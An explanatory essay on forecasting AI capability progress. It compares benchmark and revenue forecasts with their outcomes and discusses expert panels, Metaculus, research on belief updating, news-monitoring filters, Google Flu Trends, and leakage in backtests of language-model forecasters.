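The early respondents expected a gain of 1.8 in log-odds over a year, and o3 exceeded that within weeks. The later respondents expected a gain of 1.2, close to the actual gain of 1.1 in Epoch's own tests, from o3's highest score of 18.7% to the final 40.7%. Adding 1.2 to the log-odds of 18.7% gives a forecast of 43%, less than three points too high. The later respondents look too optimistic if the starting point is OpenAI's 24%, but that compares OpenAI's score with Epoch's.

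The author of Epoch's review had expected the score to clearly exceed 50% and thinks he updated too much on o3. The comparison suggests a different diagnosis for the typical respondent, who was about right on the pace of progress but began from a figure that was too high. (Different people answered before and after the announcement, so some of the shift may come from who they were.)

### Launch scores and independent scores

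A company's score can differ from an independent one for several reasons. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and could see the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch held back. Other explanations are more innocent. Binksmith and colleagues marked the 24% as unconfirmed because they did not know how much OpenAI had spent on computing power to get it. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, so Epoch may have tested a different version or used a smaller budget.

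Counting rules can also affect forecasts. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, but according to Binksmith and colleagues this was the best of five attempts, and their question allowed only one. Under their rule, the record at the end of 2024 was 62%. The median forecast for a year later was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 in log-odds, and the same gain from 62% would give about 82%. The difference in starting scores explains the overshoot only for respondents who started from o3's score, and some started from 55%.

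A forecaster who has only a launch score should assume it has a wide margin of error and replace it when an independent score comes out. If an independent tester's score will settle the question, the forecaster should also estimate what that tester would have measured at the start.

FrontierMath no longer distinguishes between the best models. The survey covered the benchmark's three original tiers, and Epoch added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

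### How the other forecasts did

Epoch's results for the main numerical questions, with the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the true value, were:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
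| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right because it pools the low forecasts made before o3 with the high ones made after it. If more people had answered in early December, the median would have been too low.

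Outdated starting figures explain part of the two largest misses. The organisers gave 35% as the record on Cybench because they did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Starting from 45%, the same expected gain in log-odds gives a forecast of 71% instead of 62%. The starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, and the same growth factor then gives a forecast of $22 billion, which was still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

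Cotra, who came third in the survey, registered her forecasts a week before o3. She was too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low. For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. By July, Rob Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026), so this forecast may also be too low.

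The results provide little evidence about who is right about the longer term. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The latter group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. The record when the survey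 opened was 1.5 hours.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By that measure, almost all of the growth that experts had expected by December had already happened. The institute reports one median for the whole survey period, so outsiders can't tell whether people who responded after 8 May reacted to the news.

The forecast was low even before Mythos. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days requires a doubling every 216 days. METR's slowest trend, a doubling every 196 days, would have given 3.7 hours, and its trend since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours.

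At the growth rate implied by the panel's forecast, the record on 8 May would have been about 1.6 hours. It was actually 3.1 hours, almost one doubling higher. A panelist updating on 9 May would have raised the year-end forecast to 6.6 hours by carrying the full surprise forward, or to 4.7 hours by carrying half of it forward. Because the panel was forecasting the longest horizon by the end of the year, the answer could be lower than 3.1 hours only if METR revised the record.

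The experts' longer forecast doesn't fit well with their shorter one. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but a horizon that starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every 216 days reaches eight hours in September 2027. Either they expected growth to slow sharply after 2026, or many of them did not work out what their first answer implied. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

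The next wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, contained no correction because it covers catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies instead. A drawback of changing a panel's questions is that a question may not come up again for many months, even if the answers have become obsolete in days.

Another advantage of a panel over AI Digest's survey is that it can ask the same people again. Wave 8 repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages don't show how much people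 disagreed about what the intervening nine months had shown. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 15% raised their answer by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that similar groups, the experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament, had both underestimated AI progress. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. AI Digest's respondents, who mostly follow AI closely and expected rapid progress, made forecasts closer to the actual benchmark results. A forecaster using the panel's medians has some reason to adjust them towards faster progress, though two surveys with different questions can't show by how much.

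Researchers can also ask panelists in advance which evidence would change their minds. In a pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much they would expect AI progress to accelerate, given several hypothetical evaluation results. If one of those results later occurs, each panelist will already have given a forecast for it.

Some of LEAP's questions ask experts to forecast opinion, so their answers need careful interpretation. Experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. The answer depends on both what AI can do and how readily future panelists will call it AGI. After LEAP's launch, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report because it had presented answers to a question of this type as ordinary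 probabilities.

### Metaculus and the date of "weakly general AI"

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, people can enter or change a forecast at any time. One of its best-known questions, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has been open since January 2020. Saved copies of the page mostly carry no date, but the number of forecasters puts them in order:

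| Forecasters | A quarter of the probability before | Median | Three quarters before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,516 | 12 December 2025 | 12 November 2027 | 22 June 2032 |
| 1,523 | 25 December 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 30 March 2032 |
| 1,663 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 |
| 1,674 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| about 1,700 | – | 17 October 2027 | – |
| about 1,800 (26 July 2026) | – | 23 August 2028 | – |

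Metaculus's median shifted earlier by seven months between the copies with 1,516 and 1,674 forecasters. It then shifted later by 16 months, although by July 2026 AI had improved a great deal and opinion in the field had become more optimistic. Wiblin describes a gloomy mood in October 2025 that reversed in December, when programmers found that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle substantial projects on its own.

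The passage of time alone can explain much of the shift to a later date. When the Metaculus question had 1,674 forecasters, they put a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026. If the crowd had learned only that no system had met the criteria by 26 July, it would have ruled out about 36% of the original probability. Its new median would have been the old 68th percentile, around the middle of 2029. The actual median was earlier, in August 2028, so the crowd seems to have treated other news, on balance, as a sign of faster progress, even though its median moved later.

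A harder sister question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, supports this explanation. According to Manifold's copy, it requires, among other things, that a system reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. Metaculus's page from when the easier question had 1,523 forecasters shows a median of 31 July 2032 for the harder one. The median was September 2032 in March 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July. Forecasters had presumably put little probability on the harder milestone arriving before 2026, so the months that passed without it barely moved the median.

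The wording of the easier question matters at least as much. Metaculus requires a "single unified software system" to meet every criterion. The criteria, which date from 2020, include a Turing test, school-level mathematics and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little commercial reason to put one system through all of these tests, but the question can't resolve until someone does so and publishes the results. A forecaster may therefore believe the abilities already exist and still give a date in 2028.

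The question was also once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly". Before quoting its dates as AGI forecasts, it helps to compare its criteria with LEAP's definition, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two medians are more than 20 years apart, largely because the definitions differ.

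Unlike the AI Futures Project, the Metaculus crowd leaves no usable record of why its forecast moved. Users can list and vote on "key factors" behind a forecast, but on the copy of the question with about 1,700 forecasters, the most popular factors are a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI becoming an art student in Vienna, with 22. Serious entries about reliable agents and delays in power supply have one vote or none.

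### Are frequent, small updates better?

Forecasters can revise their answers to an open question every day, but those on a panel can revise only when they are surveyed. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied whether the way people revise their forecasts predicts how accurate they are. They used a forecasting tournament on world politics that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Their main sample was 515 people who had revised forecasts on at least ten of the 481 questions. The median question stayed open for 81 days.

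To avoid finding a pattern by chance, they split each person's questions randomly in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

Brier score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% gives 0.5. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. The predicted scores for people one standard deviation below or above average on a single habit are:

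| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 forecasts: 0.39 | 2.8 forecasts: 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points: 0.33 | 31 points: 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the previous one | 1%: 0.35 | 37%: 0.37 |

Forecasters who make frequent, small revisions therefore tend to score better, but each effect is modest. Someone who always gave the correct answer a 59% probability would score about 0.33, compared with about 0.39 for someone who always gave it 56%. Superforecasters revised by 11 points on average and made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 20 points and 2.0 forecasts in the main sample.

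Making smaller revisions would not necessarily make a poor forecaster more accurate. People who made small revisions were better mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. People who revised frequently started with ordinary forecasts and became more accurate over time. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 20% to 30% larger, accuracy improved by 0.3%, so people were, on average, revising by close to the right amount.

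In an experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%, and Scientific American reports that trained forecasters also revised more often and in smaller steps. But the training may have helped mostly by improving their first forecasts, which would then have needed smaller changes.

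AI questions differ from those in the tournament because a single release can greatly change the answer. A FrontierMath forecaster at 11% in mid-December 2024 needed to move up by about 30 points, and a habitual ten-point step would have left most of the error. Forecasters should therefore check the evidence often and let its strength determine the size of each step. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a laboratory experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. For AI forecasters, that would mean moving too much on a viral demonstration and too little on a careful measurement.

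### A test for changing one's mind too much

Outsiders often can't say what a forecaster should have believed on a given day. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require this. It applies to a sequence of probabilities for one yes-or-no event. If p is the probability at some time:

- uncertainty = p × (1 − p)
- movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

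If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When a forecast changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1) × (p − q). A correct updater's next probability equals the current one on average, so p − q averages zero, and so does the expression. If the question resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty of the first forecast, p × (1 − p).

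Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI system will pass some test by December. A report is due in June. There is a 25% chance that it will be encouraging and raise the forecast to 50%, and a 75% chance that it will be discouraging and lower it to 10%. The four possible paths are:

| Path of the forecast | Chance of this path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 50% → 100% | 12.5% | 0.34 |
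| 20% → 50% → 0% | 12.5% | 0.34 |
| 20% → 10% → 100% | 7.5% | 0.82 |
| 20% → 10% → 0% | 67.5% | 0.02 |

The average movement, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.16, which equals 0.2 × 0.8. The forecaster updates perfectly in all four cases, but the movement is five times the average in one and an eighth of the average in another, so a single path is very weak evidence of whether someone updates well.

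The forecast's most likely path also falls twice in a row. A run of changes in one direction is normal when the likely news would lower the forecast slightly and the unlikely news would raise it a lot, as is often the case for questions about whether something will happen by a deadline.

In a single path, only extreme movement is evidence of incorrect updating, and too little movement can't prove it. For a question that starts at 50%, expected movement is 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound rejects correct updating at the 95% level only if movement exceeds 5. A more complicated proof lowers the bound to 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cut-off is closer to 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take more than eight swings between 30% and 70%.

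The test becomes informative with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 political events, from the same tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, and found 20% more movement than correct updating would produce. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that slightly larger revisions would have helped, which concerned only final forecasts in a smaller sample. A forecaster who wavers adds movement but may still end with an accurate forecast.

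The test doesn't work for forecasts of dates, which dominate discussions of AI timelines. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much it should move, but an expected value has no such bounds. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however much it swings, could be common under some pattern of evidence. To judge a sequence, we also need the forecaster's variance at each step. The medians published by Kokotajlo and Metaculus therefore can't show by themselves whether the forecasts move too much or too little.

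Greenblatt's probabilities of full automation by the end of 2028 have the right form for a statistical test of updating. They went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%, a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 0.022. A question that starts at 25% has an expected movement of 0.19 by the time it resolves, and under the simplest bound, movement would have to reach 3.75 to reject correct updating. His reversal is therefore no evidence of bad updating. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. Someone who starts each question at 25% and updates correctly would need about 16 resolved questions to reach that, with every intermediate probability recorded.

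## Broad monitoring compared with targeted search

Good updating habits don't help with evidence a forecaster never sees. Broad monitoring and targeted search each miss some of it, for different reasons.

### How Sentinel scans the news

Sentinel is a nonprofit, led by Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere, that watches for signs of global catastrophes and publishes a weekly brief. Their fundraising post, *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025), reports a staff of five part-time forecasters and the equivalent of half an engineer, and a bill of around $500 a month for AI models.

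The code for the scanning program is public. NunoSempere's *Eye of Sauron* lists the program's main sources as Google News, GDELT (a database of world news), Chinese military news, Wikipedia's current events page and Twitter, though the Twitter source is still in development. The program also reads the forum Hacker News, CNN, announcements of weapons sales and the White House's list of presidential actions. Language models filter the items, and the program groups those that remain into clusters. A person then reviews the clusters, and the forecasters discuss what that person keeps.

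The volume of news makes the automatic stage unavoidable. *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) puts it at about two million items a week. At five seconds per headline, reading them all would take about 2,800 hours, or a full week's work for 70 people. Machine reading is also expensive at this scale. The group would like to track about 100,000 Reddit communities, and a shallow reading costs roughly 50 cents per community. A single pass would therefore cost about $50,000, which would cover more than eight years of spending on models at the group's 2025 rate. To save money, a cheap model reads everything first, and a more expensive one reads only what the first selects.

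The *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* brief for 20 April 2026, for example, led with the conflict between the United States and Iran (Sempere, 2026). Its technology section covered the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's talks at the White House about its Mythos model, and British and German checks on AI risks to banks. The forecasters gave a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual answers from 5% to 25%. They also estimated the damage that attacks had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Their combined estimate was $78 billion, with individual estimates from $10 billion to $300 billion. Publishing the range is useful because the combined figure alone doesn't show that the forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of thirty.

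Some briefs also repeat an earlier forecast and show how it changed. In late 2025, for example, Sentinel lowered its estimate of the chance of an American airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December from 61% to 52% in one week.

The group's record is hard to judge. Rai and NunoSempere report a Brier score of 0.1777 but say they don't know what to compare it with, since they don't select questions by difficulty. The score also covers only the questions the forecasters asked. If the filter discards an important story, nobody writes a question about it and the score doesn't change.

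The scan seems able to catch some things early. The brief for the last week of 2024, which Nuño Sempere shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek among its top items. A month later, the company's next model triggered a sell-off in AI stocks. But a few good catches don't show how many stories the scan missed.

Sentinel's definition of importance also limits its value for estimating AI capability. The program looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for their precursors. The April brief therefore discussed Opus 4.7 mainly as a possible hacking tool and noted that it did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Someone tracking time horizons would need a different filter, such as one that keeps any item likely to move the estimate by a quarter of a doubling. At METR's 131-day doubling time, that is 33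 days of progress.

Rai and NunoSempere consider the trend lines of Epoch AI and METR valuable in some futures but "too brittle in a large swath of futures". They would rather watch specific threats as they arise, such as drone warfare or Reddit reports of AI-related psychosis, which no benchmark would reveal. But forecasters usually need a trend line to tell whether news about what the best systems can do is surprising.

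### The arithmetic of false alarms

Important items are rare, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 2,000 items arrive in a week and 4 of them are important. A filter that catches 90% of the important items and wrongly passes 2% of the others would pass 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 important items and 0.02 × 1,996 = 39.9 unimportant ones. The forecaster gets about 44 alerts, of which about 4 are important. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than seven hours a week.

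A second filter can cut this work a great deal, at the price of more misses:

| Filters | Items the second filter reads | Important items kept per week | False alarms per week | Share of alerts that are real | Important items missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter only | – | 3.6 | 39.9 | 8% | 21 |
| Second filter keeps 90% of important items and 10% of false alarms | 44 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 45% | 40 |
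| Second filter makes many of the same mistakes and keeps 50% of false alarms | 44 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 14% | 40 |
| Looser first filter, then a second filter | 204 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 33% | 25 |

In the second row, the forecaster has seven alerts to check instead of 44, but misses nearly twice as many important items in a year and can't tell this from the inbox. The third row shows what might happen if both filters are similar language models that let through the same exaggerated headlines.

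In the last row, the first filter passes 98% of the important items and 10% of the rest. The extra false alarms are mostly easy to recognise, so the calculation assumes that the second filter passes only 2% of them, along with 10% of the hard ones. This arrangement misses far fewer important items than the second row does, but it requires enough resources for the better filter to read 204 items instead of 44. That is why it makes sense for Sentinel's first pass to use few resources.

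At Sentinel's volume, the same 2% error rate would produce 40,000 false alarms a week. Reducing that to 40 would require an error rate of one in 50,000. Grouping reports of the same event helps a lot, but it matters whether they are grouped before or after filtering. If an unimportant story appears in 100 articles and each has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 87%. In practice the chance is lower, because similar articles tend to produce the same errors. A forecaster can still reduce the problem by judging the cluster as a whole instead of keeping it because one article passed.

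Measuring the miss rate directly is impractical. In the first row, the 1,956 discarded items contain 0.4 important ones on average, so someone who reread 200 discarded items every week would find a missed one about every 24 weeks. It takes a forecaster much less work to list the developments that turned out to matter over the past six months and check whether the filter passed the first report of each.

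### What a stated question changes

A targeted search starts with a much higher proportion of relevant documents. Suppose a forecaster looks for evidence on one question and finds 40 documents, 10 of which are relevant. The filter from the first row would keep an average of 9 of the relevant documents and 0.6 of the 30 irrelevant ones, so 94% of its selections would be worth reading. The filter is no more accurate than before, but the search has already excluded most of the irrelevant material.

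With a stated question, forecasters can also seek evidence that nobody would have published otherwise, as METR did with its three questions for Anthropic. They can look for contrary evidence too, while a news scan mostly returns what journalists and users found exciting. Negative results and quiet corrections, such as METR's March revision of its own time horizons, seldom get news coverage.

A targeted search can miss relevant evidence because it finds only what the question names. A forecaster who looked up the latest time horizon every week in the summer of 2026 would have found almost nothing new for months. OpenAI published figures on real research tasks in that period, but they contain no time horizon, so the search would have missed them. A question about how well agents complete long tasks would have found them. Forecasters can easily word a question too narrowly because they write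 it using measures they already know.

Choosing when to stop searching is a less visible problem. Suppose the sources on a claim are evenly divided, and a searcher reads up to ten, stopping as soon as most of those read support the claim. The search will end with a majority in support about 75% of the time. This does little harm to a searcher who weighs every source properly, because a lead of one source is weak evidence, but it can badly mislead a reader who learns only that the search supported the claim.

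Setting the number of sources beforehand removes the temptation. Another option is to have two people search separately and compare their results. If one finds 12 relevant documents, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so they can reasonably stop. If only 4 are the same, the estimated total is 30 and they have found 18, which leaves about 12 still to find. The method assumes the searches are independent. Two people who use the same search engine will tend to find the same documents and conclude too early that they have found nearly everything.

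### Medical reviews that stay open

Medical researchers have combined the two methods in *living systematic reviews*. Reviewers fix a narrow question and rules for which studies count, as in an ordinary review, but repeat the search at short intervals, often monthly, and add any new studies. Because this takes a lot of work, they generally reserve it for questions that matter to decisions, where the existing evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the answer.

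In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005, looking for signals that a review needed updating, such as a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect or a change in its statistical significance. The median review lasted 5.5 years before such a signal appeared, but 23% had one within two years and 7% were already out of date on the day of publication.

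The same 50% threshold gives a rough comparison with AI. A time horizon grows by 50% in 0.58 doublings, which takes 77 days at METR's 131-day doubling time, 115 days on its slowest trend and 52 days on its fastest. By this measure, an AI capability estimate goes out of date about 26 times as fast as the median medical review. A monthly search is about the minimum for AI, although it is frequent for medicine.

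Reviewers' method of combining results carries over less well to AI capability. A drug's effect on a disease is roughly constant, so a trial from 2015 is still informative, and pooling more trials makes the estimate more precise. AI capability changes over time, so averaging GPT-5's time horizon with that of Claude Opus 4.6 would give a precise figure that describes neither model. Forecasters have to adjust older results for the trend before combining them with new ones, and they become less certain with every month since the last measurement. The practice worth copying is fixing the question and the selection rules before the results come in.

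### Why Google Flu Trends went wrong

Google Flu Trends shows the risk of relying on a continuous signal alone. Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many doctor visits in the United States were for flu-like illness. Official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came out about two weeks late. The method worked well at first, but by February 2013 its estimates were more than double the CDC's.

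*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The paper identified two main causes. Google had chosen the search terms from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, so some matched the flu season by coincidence. Google had also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting further searches, which altered how often people searched for flu-related terms regardless of how many were ill.

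Projections from the delayed CDC counts were more accurate than Google's live flu estimates, with an average error of 0.311 compared with 0.486. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, a quarter lower than with the CDC counts alone. Google's estimates therefore contained useful information, but they needed continual correction.

The correction can be simple. Suppose the live signal was 5% two weeks ago and the official count for that week, just published, is 3%. The signal was too high by a factor of 5/3, so if it is now 6%, the corrected estimate is 6% × 3/5 = 3.6%.

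AI forecasters can make a similar correction to time horizons inferred from ECI scores. The inferred horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 hours, 0.5 doublings above METR's standard figure of 11.3. Applying the whole correction to GPT-6 Astra would lower its inferred horizon from 28 hours to about 20. But individual models scatter around the line by 0.83 doublings, so one comparison is weak evidence of a lasting bias. If the forecaster thinks a lasting bias has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, this comparison gets a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.69) = 0.27, which lowers Astra's estimate only to 25.5 hours. Ten comparisons with the same average difference would get a weight of 0.78 and lower it to 21.3 hours.

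Lazer and colleagues had a new official flu count every week, while METR publishes results far less often, and each one is for a different model. The official measurements can also fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated three months before the notice about values above 16 hours. Flu returns to familiar levels every year, but the best AI models keep moving into a range where nobody has checked the signal.

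The drift is probably worse in AI. People who searched for flu symptoms had no interest in Google's estimate, but AI companies know which benchmarks outsiders watch and can train for them. If they do, models would gain ECI points faster than they gain ability at other work, and the inferred horizons would be too long by a growing amount. Only new formal measurements on different tasks would reveal the error.

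### Automated forecasters that read the news

Language models can also run the targeted search themselves. An automated forecaster typically takes a question, writes search queries, selects and summarises the articles it finds, produces several forecasts and averages them. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built such a system and tested what each part contributed. Their Brier score omits the factor of 2 in the earlier formula, so always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. GPT-4 without news or extra training scored 0.206. Adding news search improved this to 0.186, and further training improved it to 0.179. The human crowd scored 0.149, so search closed about a third of the gap between the plain model and the crowd.

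Later comparisons with people used stronger models. In Metaculus's quarterly tournaments, a score of zero means that bots were as accurate as the site's professional forecasters. *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, an overview from mid-2025, reports that the best team of bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.6 in the fourth and −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025. The apparent decline may partly reflect different questions. In early 2025, a standard bot built on OpenAI's o1 beat all the custom-built ones, which suggests that the choice of model mattered more at that time than clever searching. Early results for the next quarter showed custom bots ahead.

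ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, tests models with and without news. However, the comparison in *Forecasting AI Forecasting* uses each model's score under its best conditions, so it can't show how much the news contributed. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that their system, which searches news repeatedly, matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On harder questions from active prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market, but combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone, a pattern also seen with flu.

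Many results come from backtests, which test a system on past events, and later information can easily leak into them. A researcher might ask about an event in March and limit the search to pages from before then. But websites edit old pages, add links to recent stories and sometimes show the wrong date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib et al., 2026) examined Google searches with this kind of date limit. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained substantial later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. A model using these pages had a Brier score of 0.108, where lower is better. With pages free of later information it scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

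If leaks gave the system the answer to 41% of the questions and it did as well as before on the rest, its score would be 0.59 × 0.242 = 0.143. The measured score of 0.108 is lower still, so less direct hints must have helped too. The full drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is 0.134, more than six times the improvement that Halawi and colleagues got from searching. The systems and questions differ, but even a modest leak could account for a gain as large as theirs.

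Corrected time horizons can leak into a backtest in a way that no date filter would catch. METR's page now shows the corrected figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a backtest set on 25 February 2026 would use it, although forecasters at the time saw 14.5 hours.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that if researchers can already score a question whose deadline is in the future, the event has probably happened. A system that says yes to all such questions will look very perceptive. Live tests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. But testing forecasts a year ahead takes a year, and by then the model is out of date.

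However well it searches, a question-answering bot has the blind spot of any targeted search. Someone has to think of the question.

### Letting the monitor start the search

The two methods work better as a sequence, in which monitoring decides when to search and formal results correct both. A forecaster who wants to keep an estimate of the longest time horizon up to date could work as follows:

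1. Write down the current estimate, its uncertainty and the next values expected from each signal.
2. Scan broadly with a loose, cheap filter and a stricter second one, and compare each surviving item with what the estimate already implied.
3. Start a targeted search when the expected change is large enough. The search has a written question, a fixed budget and a list of what would count against the claim.
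4. Update the estimate once for all the evidence from the same origin, and record the reason.
5. When a formal result arrives, replace the inferred value, recalculate the bias of each signal and check which early reports the filter missed.

In the third step, the forecaster calculates the expected change by multiplying the probability that the alert is real by how far it would move the estimate if it is. If an alert has a 45% chance of being real and would move the estimate by 0.6 doublings, the expected change is 0.27 doublings, or 35 days of progress, which is probably worth an afternoon of checking. If the chance is 8%, the expected change is six days, and the forecaster can wait for a second report.

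Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how broad monitoring could have helped. On 20 April 2026, the day the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey, Sentinel's brief reported that Anthropic had a model more capable than Opus 4.7 and considered it too dangerous to release. The brief did not include a time horizon, but it gave panelists a good reason to look for evidence of one 18 days before METR published its figure of 3.1 hours.

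Suppose the panelist had expected an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours for early May, with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, and the search had produced an estimate of 3 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The search estimate gets a weight of 0.26, so the combined estimate rises to 1.9 hours, and a year-end forecast at the experts' median of 3.4 hours rises to 4.0. This change is cautious, which is appropriate for an inferred value. METR's result would then have moved the forecast further and shown that the search estimate was close, which would justify giving similar searches more weight in future.

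Forecasters should set aside some time from triggered searches each week to read unfiltered material. Each formal result makes the filter better at finding developments like those that mattered before, so without this reading the monitor could gradually become a targeted search for the kinds of surprises that have already happened. rai and NunoSempere want their forecasters to spend less time reading Twitter themselves and more time deciding what the software should watch. That is a good use of limited time, provided somebody still looks at the raw feed occasionally.

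The design also needs someone to act on the alerts. Sempere and Sur planned for Sentinel's forecasters to alert an emergency team when a risk became high enough. By July 2026, Sentinel described that team as "somewhat inactive". A forecaster of AI capability would fail in a similar way by collecting interesting alerts but never using them to revise an estimate.

### What no public search can reach

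Some evidence isn't public, so even a good search won't find it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended partly on unreleased models, whose scores outsiders could not look up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another case in his newsletter. The startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to find a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and a proof-checking program accepted it. Outsiders learned what the model could do because the startup chose to announce it.

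Silence is therefore weak evidence that a capability doesn't exist. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a system that can do a certain task. If the company would have a 90% chance of announcing such a system, hearing nothing lowers the probability that it exists to 9%. If the chance of an announcement is only 10%, the probability falls only to 47%. Commercial secrecy and safety concerns both make companies less likely to announce a system, particularly one that speeds up their own research.

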